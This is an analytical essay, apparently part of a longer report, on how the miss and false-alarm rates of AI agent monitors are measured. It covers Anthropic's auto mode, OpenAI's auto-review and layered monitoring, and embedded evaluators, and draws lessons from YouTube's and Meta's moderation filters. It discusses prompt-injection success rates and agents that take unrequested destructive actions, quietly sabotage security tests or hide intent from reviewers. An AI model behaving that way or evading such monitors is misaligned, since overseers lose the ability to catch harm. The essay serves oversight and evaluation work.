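Apollo's test lasted two weeks and used synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the monitor against them. Apollo then retested the monitor on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the monitor caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

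If m is the old miss rate, the new one is therefore about

m / 2 + 0.02 × (1 − m)

An old miss rate of 12% becomes 7.8%. The changes lower the miss rate when it was above about 4% and raise it when it was below that. So a change that clearly improves a monitor on hard cases can make it slightly worse on a set it already handled well, such as one where it missed only 2%.

The held-out set makes this retest better evidence than one on only the shared attacks, which Anthropic could have fitted the monitor to. But the published drop from 12% to 7% combines the two sets, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for the held-out one. It also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. The attacks were built to find failures, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

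No published result supports applying the formula to the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, which would give 10%. The information Anthropic added, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work, helps in judging how much damage an action could do, but not what a user meant by "clean up the PR." An earlier attempt to fix such misses by changing the prompt did more harm than good.

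The August announcement also gives no new false-alarm rate, so readers can compare the March and August versions only on missed attacks. Better information can reduce both kinds of error, but a monitor that blocked more readily would also have missed fewer attacks.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

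These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm among all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would be slightly worse. Users also choose their mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be working on riskier systems. The comparison makes it somewhat more plausible that auto mode prevents harm, but we can't calculate a miss rate from it.

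### What OpenAI's approval rates can and can't show

In OpenAI's auto-review, the agent acts freely inside a sandbox, and a separate model approves or denies each request to do something outside it. In April 2026, that model was GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues report five figures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox approved, internal traffic | 99.1% |
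| All actions allowed, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Synthetic overeager actions denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections denied, three attack categories | 99.3% |
| Attack transcripts with at least one denial, MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% |

The 99.93% share of actions allowed depends mostly on the sandbox. In the snapshot described in the first section, the reviewer never saw 9,280 of the 10,000 actions. If it had denied 72 of the remaining 720 instead of 7, the share allowed would still have been 99.3%. The figure still describes the user's experience well. Of the seven denials, four led the agent to a safer alternative and three made it stop and ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

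The 99.1% approval rate is more informative about the reviewer, but it is one minus a flag rate, so it has the same limits. The table gives three situations that would each produce 90 denials in 10,000 requests.

| Dangerous requests | Correct denials | False alarms | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| 500 | 90 | 0 | 410 |

Trębacz and colleagues measured this 0.9% denial rate on requests that users had approved. It is best read as an approximate upper limit on the false-alarm rate for this traffic, because some of the denials were probably correct. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, users approved most dangerous commands, and Trębacz and colleagues list careless approval as a reason to build auto-review. The denial rate does not measure how often auto-review misses dangerous requests.

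The only evidence on misses comes from the synthetic results. The last row of the first table uses a different unit from the others, because it counts an attack as caught if the reviewer would deny any action in the transcript. Denials unrelated to the attack can inflate this figure. If a transcript contained 50 reviewed actions and the reviewer had an independent 0.9% chance of wrongly denying each one, there would be a 36% chance of at least one denial even if the reviewer didn't recognize the attack. The published 96.1% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of harmless transcripts with at least one denial.

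An outside test produced less favorable results. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Anthropic reports that 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 5.83% succeeded with auto-review on. The sandbox and the reviewer together therefore stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. By comparison, the reviewer had denied 99.3% of OpenAI's own synthetic injections.

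The gap may partly reflect attacks that the reviewer never saw, rather than attacks it misjudged, because it sees only requests to leave the sandbox. The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in OpenAI's own, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before the results came out. A competitor paid for the test. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a reviewer's recall on test cases as a measure of how well the whole system protects users.

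In the same test, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. This is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average without it. If that average covers the same three models, about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. The ten runs of each scenario also aren't independent. In the worst case, where every run of a scenario has the same outcome, the 720 attempts count as only 72, and the true success rate could be as high as 4%.

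Human and AI testers found cases in which auto-review wrongly approved commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect it to offer guarantees. A model that hides its intent might also never ask to leave the sandbox, so OpenAI relies on other monitors for that case.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI uses a longer chain of monitors for the agents that its own employees use. According to its October 2026 description, activation probes form the first layer. A model then reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows. People respond to what remains. OpenAI says the purpose is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates, so a missed case can still be worth finding after the action has happened, whereas auto mode has to decide before the action runs.

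A chain like this can cut a large volume of activity down to an amount people can read. If each of four layers passed on only 10% of the benign transcripts it received, 100 out of a million would reach a person. But the chain can also lose real cases. If each layer passed on 95% of those, about 81% would reach a person, and nobody would read the other 19%. A designer who wants 90% recall from four layers needs about 97.4% from each.

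At OpenAI, several models, including older ones, read each transcript from the company's coding agents. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their outputs. Suppose two monitors each have 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. Flagging a transcript when either monitor flags it gives 96% recall and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Requiring both to flag it lowers recall to 64% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%.

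| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if both flag the item | 64% | 0.01% |
| Alert if either flags it | 96% | 2% |

The second rule suits an early layer, where later layers can remove the false alarms, and the first rule suits a late layer. Since models' errors are correlated, both rules will change the rates less than this.

The main danger in a chain is that later layers never receive what the first one dropped. OpenAI's random pass-through sample sends 5% of unflagged activity onward, which makes these misses measurable but barely improves recall. Suppose the probes screen a million transcripts, flag 100,000 and miss 200 real cases. The sample adds 45,000 transcripts to the next layer's work, an increase of 45%, and contains about ten of the 200 misses.

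It is useful for the estimate it provides. If the next layer has 90% recall and finds nine of the ten, each represents 20 cases. Correcting for the layer's own misses then gives an estimate of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90 to 380. A company could get such an estimate every month without labeling a random sample, because people would only need to confirm the cases that the later layers find.

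The sample can't reveal cases that every layer misses. If the model reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of cases as the probes and flags only two of those ten, the estimate falls to about 44. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests. These audits could measure the recall of the whole chain if people read a random sample of the traffic that every layer cleared.

OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Recall on recorded incidents is most useful when reported separately for each severity level, because minor incidents are usually more common and would dominate an overall figure. A monitor that caught 225 of 300 minor incidents and 18 of 20 severe ones would have an overall recall of 76%, despite catching 90% of the severe ones. With only 20 severe incidents, though, the 95% confidence interval for that 90% runs from 70% to 97%,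 so the data couldn't establish that the monitor is better at catching severe incidents than minor ones. Severe incidents are also the most likely to be discovered without a monitor, so a set of them is less biased toward what monitors can already detect.

Replaying the same incidents through several models is a good way to choose a monitor, but a company still has to compare the models at equal false-alarm rates. Otherwise, the comparison will favor the model that flags most readily.

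### What embedded evaluators could settle

Nearly all the figures above come from the companies that built the monitors, and outsiders lack the transcripts to check them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how such monitoring also relies on people to judge flagged activity and decide how to respond. A monitor's published recall doesn't account for their errors.

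Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies. A developer would state specific safety claims, and the evaluators would try to verify or falsify them and report publicly on the results. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this to monitors and proposes six claims, including that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect an agent operating without authorization inside the company, and that the monitors themselves are trusted.

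The claim about coverage is the easiest to settle, because evaluators can compare the company's records of agent activity with the monitor's. Even a small gap in coverage could matter a great deal. If monitors cover 98% of activity and catch 90% of the misbehavior in it, but a fifth of all misbehavior happens in the other 2%, they catch only 72% overall. Misbehavior might be concentrated in that 2% if it comes from unusual setups with fewer restrictions.

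Detection is harder to measure. Unlike outsiders, evaluators with access could record how each incident came to light, so that nobody tests a monitor only on the cases it found, and label a random sample of cleared activity without knowing the monitor's verdict. They could also write test cases the developer never sees, as Apollo did for auto mode, and measure false alarms with the same version of the monitor. For Anthropic, this would supply the missing half of the August comparison.

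Such a team would still struggle to rule out rare misses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, or about 4,000 hours in total. If they spent all of that time reading cleared transcripts, at five minutes each, they would read about 48,000. If they found no misbehavior, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 16,000 cleared transcripts contained any. Out of ten million cleared transcripts, up to about 600 could still contain misbehavior. The team would also have other work, since the pilot's questions include whether training encourages models to subvert oversight and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

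Evaluators may therefore contribute more by checking how a company produced its figures than by estimating recall from scratch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends examining whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they flag harm reliably, and whether people escalate and review the flags properly. It also recommends doing this continuously. A single assessment goes out of date when the company replaces the monitor. Apollo Research similarly proposes new tests whenever a new version ships.

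How much this evidence settles will depend on how much access outside assessors get. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on November 16, 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. An evaluator who sees only the transcripts a company selects can't draw a random sample, and so can't put an upper limit on how much the monitors missed. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn from its reports whether it drew its own sample. Apollo also sells a monitoring product, Watcher, which gives it a commercial interest in how companies judge monitors. Its results would be more convincing if a second assessor independently labeled the same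 sample.

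## What deployed content moderation and misuse filters show

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly published error rates for their coding-agent monitors at a single setting. YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have changed the operating points of deployed filters and reported the results. YouTube became stricter in 2020, and Meta became more lenient in 2025. Neither could fully count both false positives and false negatives, so each had to decide which to prioritize reducing.

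### YouTube's stricter filter in 2020

Software flags most of the videos that YouTube removes. Human reviewers normally check many of these videos before removal, and each quarter they clear millions of others that the software flagged. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the two options YouTube had when the pandemic sent most reviewers home in March 2020. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or it could let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. YouTube chose the second option and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

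In effect, YouTube switched off the second stage of a staged monitor for many videos. The table shows what happened to removals and appeals.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, share of appeals | Reinstated, share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
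| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| A later quarter, no more recent than 2024 | 9.1 million | 369,398 | 46,372 | 13% | 0.5% |

The 2019 figures come from Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), the 2020 figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the last row from Google's *Transparency Report*. The first row is only roughly comparable with the others because YouTube later corrected its appeal and reinstatement counts for that quarter, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Some reinstatements also reverse removals from the previous quarter.

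The reinstatements suggest that at least 1.4% of the removals in the strict quarter were mistakes. They give no useful upper limit, because about 97% of removals drew no appeal. An estimate requires an assumption about who appeals. Successful appeals rose by a factor of 3.93 from the first quarter to the second, and failed ones by a factor of 1.31. If uploaders were as likely to appeal as before, wrongful and correct removals grew by the same factors:

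wrongful + correct = 6.1 million

3.93 × wrongful + 1.31 × correct = 11.4 million

This gives 1.3 million wrongful removals in the first quarter and 5.1 million, or 45% of all removals, in the second, strict quarter.

But at the same time, YouTube stopped issuing strikes, penalties that can lead to an uploader losing their channel, for most videos removed without human review. An uploader who gets no strike has less reason to appeal. If that made everyone a fifth less likely to appeal, the same equations give about 2.1 million wrongful removals, less than a fifth of the total. These mistakes rose at least fourfold unless uploaders had become more willing to appeal, but we can't tell from the appeals whether wrongful removals made up a fifth of the total or nearly half.

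The benefit to viewers is harder to measure. YouTube estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos by having reviewers judge a random sample. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put this share at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Reuters' *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* reported that the rate had been steady for six quarters, which include the strict period, so nearly doubling removals produced no visible drop in the rate.

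One reason may be that few people had seen the extra videos. Of the videos YouTube removed in the strict quarter, 42% had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Removing such videos barely affects a measure based on views, although some might have become popular later. Alternatively, the stricter filter may have kept the rate from rising when there were fewer reviewers to catch what the software missed. No platform ran the old filter under the same conditions, so the figures fit both explanations. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reported that the company was bringing reviewers back by September.

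Facebook also lost most of its reviewers that spring. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that hate speech removals rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, which the company credited to better detection. Removals of suicide and self-injury content, which relied heavily on human reviewers, fell. The company couldn't always offer appeals and didn't measure how common violent content and nudity were, so it had less information about wrongful removals and missed violations when its operating point moved most.

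### Meta's more lenient filter in 2025

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten removals were mistakes. In January 2025, it announced that it would remove less. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, required more than one layer of review for some removals, gave some classifiers additional signals, and turned off systems that made too many mistakes. It also relied more on user reports for less severe violations.

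Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March and cut them by more than 75% by the second quarter, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A company can halve its mistaken removals by halving all its removals, without becoming more accurate. eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million bullying posts, down from 7.9 million. If 15% of removals were wrong in both quarters, mistaken removals for hate speech would have fallen by 54%.

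Precision is a better measure of accuracy because it doesn't depend directly on the number of removals. The December estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. So precision has probably improved, by between one or two percentage points and about ten.

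Meta measures the harm from lenient moderation by prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. It reported little change in prevalence for most kinds of content, with the exception of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the work to reduce mistakes |
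| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share tripled in a year and a half. The second-quarter explanation is the most credible evidence here that leniency raised the share, because Meta had an interest in finding another cause. Adjusting detection settings reduced the share by about a fifth at the end of 2025 (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026), which also suggests that these settings matter. But we can't tell from the table how much of the tripling came from higher thresholds, because the largest recorded jump coincided with a change in how people labeled the samples.

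The stability of the other categories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules as well as its filters, for example on what people may say about immigration and gender. Removals and prevalence are both measured against the rules in force at the time, so a newly permitted post counts toward neither. Posts that were hateful under the old rules could therefore become more common without raising measured prevalence. Removal counts for hateful posts also don't show how much of the change came from the higher thresholds and how much from the looser rules.

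A company that changes its rules and raises its cutoff at the same time can separate the two effects if it plans ahead. It can keep scoring posts against the old cutoff without acting on the result, and have people label a random sample of the posts that only the old cutoff would have removed, under both the old and the new rules. Suppose that 60 of 100 such posts break the old rules, and 20 of those 60 also break the new ones. The new rules allow the other 40, and the higher cutoff misses the 20 that are still violations. The same test would work for an agent monitor whose owner changes the policy and the cutoff in the same week.

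### What appeals leave out

Appeals give a platform labels it did not have to look for, but only for removals that someone contested. Uploaders are more likely to appeal when a removal harms them more and when they expect to win. YouTube's creator liaison argued that a very high or very low rate of overturned removals would be a bad sign (Tubefilter, 2020). A low rate could mean that the filter is accurate or that appeal reviewers rarely admit mistakes.

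The number of appeals also depends on whether the platform accepts them and how it counts them. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that Instagram reported no appeals in the second quarter of 2020 because it had limited the option to appeal. Two years later, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), Facebook and Instagram began counting cases in which people had disagreed with a decision and the company had reviewed it again, so a rise in reported appeals across that change would not show whether the filter had changed.

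Far more appeals data comes from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision internally and then take it to an independent body. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions internally, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Neither percentage estimates the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people who pursue an appeal are likely to have better cases than most.

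Appeals can even reveal misses. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, also accepts complaints about posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the year to March 2026, it reviewed about 1,400 such decisions on alleged hate speech and overturned 70% (Euronews, 2026). Somebody had seen, reported and then disputed each of these posts, so the 70% doesn't estimate how much hate speech platforms miss overall. It does show that platforms often misjudge a post even after a person reports it, and a better cutoff for an automatic filter wouldn't fix those errors.

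### What prevalence leaves out

Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric because it covers violating content the company missed. The proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them, makes the company look better. Facebook's rate for hate speech was above 97%, but a filter that finds 97 of 100 removed posts may have missed a thousand others. YouTube's statement that it can detect 94% of violating content automatically almost certainly refers to a similar rate, though it is easy to mistake for recall.

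Prevalence comes from a random sample, so it avoids the selection problem of appeals. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes a procedure in which people label a sample of views. Two people may judge the same item, and a third breaks ties. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where those violations are more common, as in the stratified samples described earlier. The measure excludes private messages.

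Counting views instead of posts is reasonable for content that does harm by being seen. But it gives one view of a threat the same weight as one view of a film clip with a moment of nudity. A platform can also lower prevalence by removing the same posts sooner.

The people who label the sample can change the measured violation rate as much as the filter can. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a measured rise in violent content to better training for labelers, and Meta gave the same explanation for several categories in late 2025. Platforms also write the rules that labelers apply. Writing about YouTube, the NZ Herald noted that a company that judges fewer videos to be violations may report a lower rate, and that no outsider had audited the figures. Stricter rules can also raise the rate, and YouTube's rose slightly in 2025 after it tightened its rules on gambling.

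Language models now do some of this labeling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs every day. The system uses importance sampling to favor widely seen and suspicious posts, and a language model then labels the sample. This is at least ten times cheaper than human review. Before launching a measure, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people.

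The model's false alarms are the main danger, as in any estimate of a rare behavior, so the company distrusts a sudden rise in estimated prevalence. Before accepting the change as real, it has the model relabel the same posts and sends the most influential ones to experts. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a team that relied on complaints would see the problem differently.

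Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected prevalence internally, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the model's false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a prevalence of 0.2%, that limit is 0.02%. Because the harm is so rare, people would have to check about 15,000 harmless posts without finding a false alarm to be 95% confident that the model's rate is below the limit.

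Another problem is that similar models used to enforce the rules and to measure prevalence could miss the same violations. Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI for both. Its next report attributed a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but people would still need to label part of the sample without AI help to check it.

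### Error rates under European law

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law defines neither accuracy nor whose judgment counts as correct. If accuracy means the share of decisions that are correct, even a filter that removes nothing is highly accurate when violations are rare. A platform could also choose the test set and metric that made it look best.

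Wei and colleagues argue that the law's purpose calls for separate precision and recall figures. Wrongful removals interfere with free expression and missed violations leave people exposed to discrimination, so a single combined figure would hide which right the platform was sacrificing. They calculate recall by estimating from a stratified sample how many violating posts remain. The prevalence figures that Meta and YouTube publish can't be used for this estimate because they are based on views, while removals are counted in posts.

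The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has since standardized the reports, with data from July 2025 onward and the first common reports due in early 2026. A shared format makes the figures easier to find and compare, but they still won't be equally trustworthy if one platform labels a random sample and another counts successful appeals. In the first half of 2025, 99% of the decisions concerned platforms' own rules, so an error is usually a departure from a standard that the platform can change.

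### Filters for dangerous requests

AI companies face the same choice when they filter requests for help with dangerous projects such as building a chemical weapon. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. The company described in plain language which subjects to allow and which to block, had a model generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. An early version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests.

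*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the version that followed. On 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic combined two of the methods in this reference by measuring misses on constructed positives and false alarms on presumed-benign traffic. When it invited the public to attack the system, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, so a low miss rate on synthetic attacks doesn't guarantee protection against persistent attackers.

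*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's next generation, a staged monitor. Classifiers that need little compute, including activation probes, screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million, whereas the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points would add 3,800. Even so, if 1 request in 100,000 were dangerous, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate that because refusing a harmless request only slightly inconveniences a user, while helping with a weapon could lead to many deaths.

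Some safeguards introduced in 2026 further reduce the harm of a false alarm by sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Suppose a miss costs $1,000, a refusal costs a harmless user $1, and an answer from a weaker model costs that user 10 cents. Under the cost rule, switching from refusals to the weaker model lowers the cutoff from a probability of about 0.1% to about 0.01%, so the filter can flag many more requests. This works only if the weaker model cannot help with the dangerous request or refuses to. The company may also learn of fewer false alarms through complaints, since users may not notice a slightly worse answer.

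Some rare events call for helping the user instead of blocking them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change such numbers considerably.

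The arithmetic supports that warning. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless messages would report a rate of 0.01% even if no user was psychotic or manic. The choice of unit also matters, since 0.07% of users is 70,000 people in every 100 million. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in these situations agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the quality of the replies, not which users were in danger, but their disagreement suggests that more labels alone would not produce an undisputed rate.

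### From posts to agents

Much of this experience carries over to agent monitors. A team should expect its measured miss rate to change when labelers get new training. It should record every policy change alongside every cutoff change, and if false alarms fall, it should check how much the monitor still flags before concluding that the monitor has become more accurate. It can also set different operating points for different harms, as YouTube did for child safety.

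The precision of content moderation doesn't carry over to agent monitors. Meta removes less than 1% of what people post on Facebook and Instagram, and less than 0.1% by mistake, which gives a precision of about 90%. An agent monitor with a similar false-alarm rate would have a precision of only about 50% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, as calculated earlier.

Content moderation's methods for finding misses do not carry over to monitoring agents. People who see a hateful post can report it, but when an agent quietly weakens a security test, there may be no victim who knows that anything happened, so nobody reports the sabotage. Users do complain when a monitor blocks ordinary work. A team that tunes its monitor on complaints will hear almost only about false positives, and will tend to raise the cutoff until the complaints stop.

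Random samples avoid that bias, but they are poor at measuring the rarest harms. Meta's example of an upper limit for terrorist propaganda is 0.04% of views. In a million agent transcripts, the same limit would allow up to 400 undetected cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the damage can be undone. YouTube could restore wrongly removed videos, which made it easier to justify giving priority to avoiding misses. When an agent monitor wrongly blocks a deletion, the agent usually only has to retry, but wrongly allowing one may destroy the only copy of the data. For irreversible actions, a team that can't count either kind of error has good reason to accept more false alarms, provided they don't become so frequent that users turn the monitor off.
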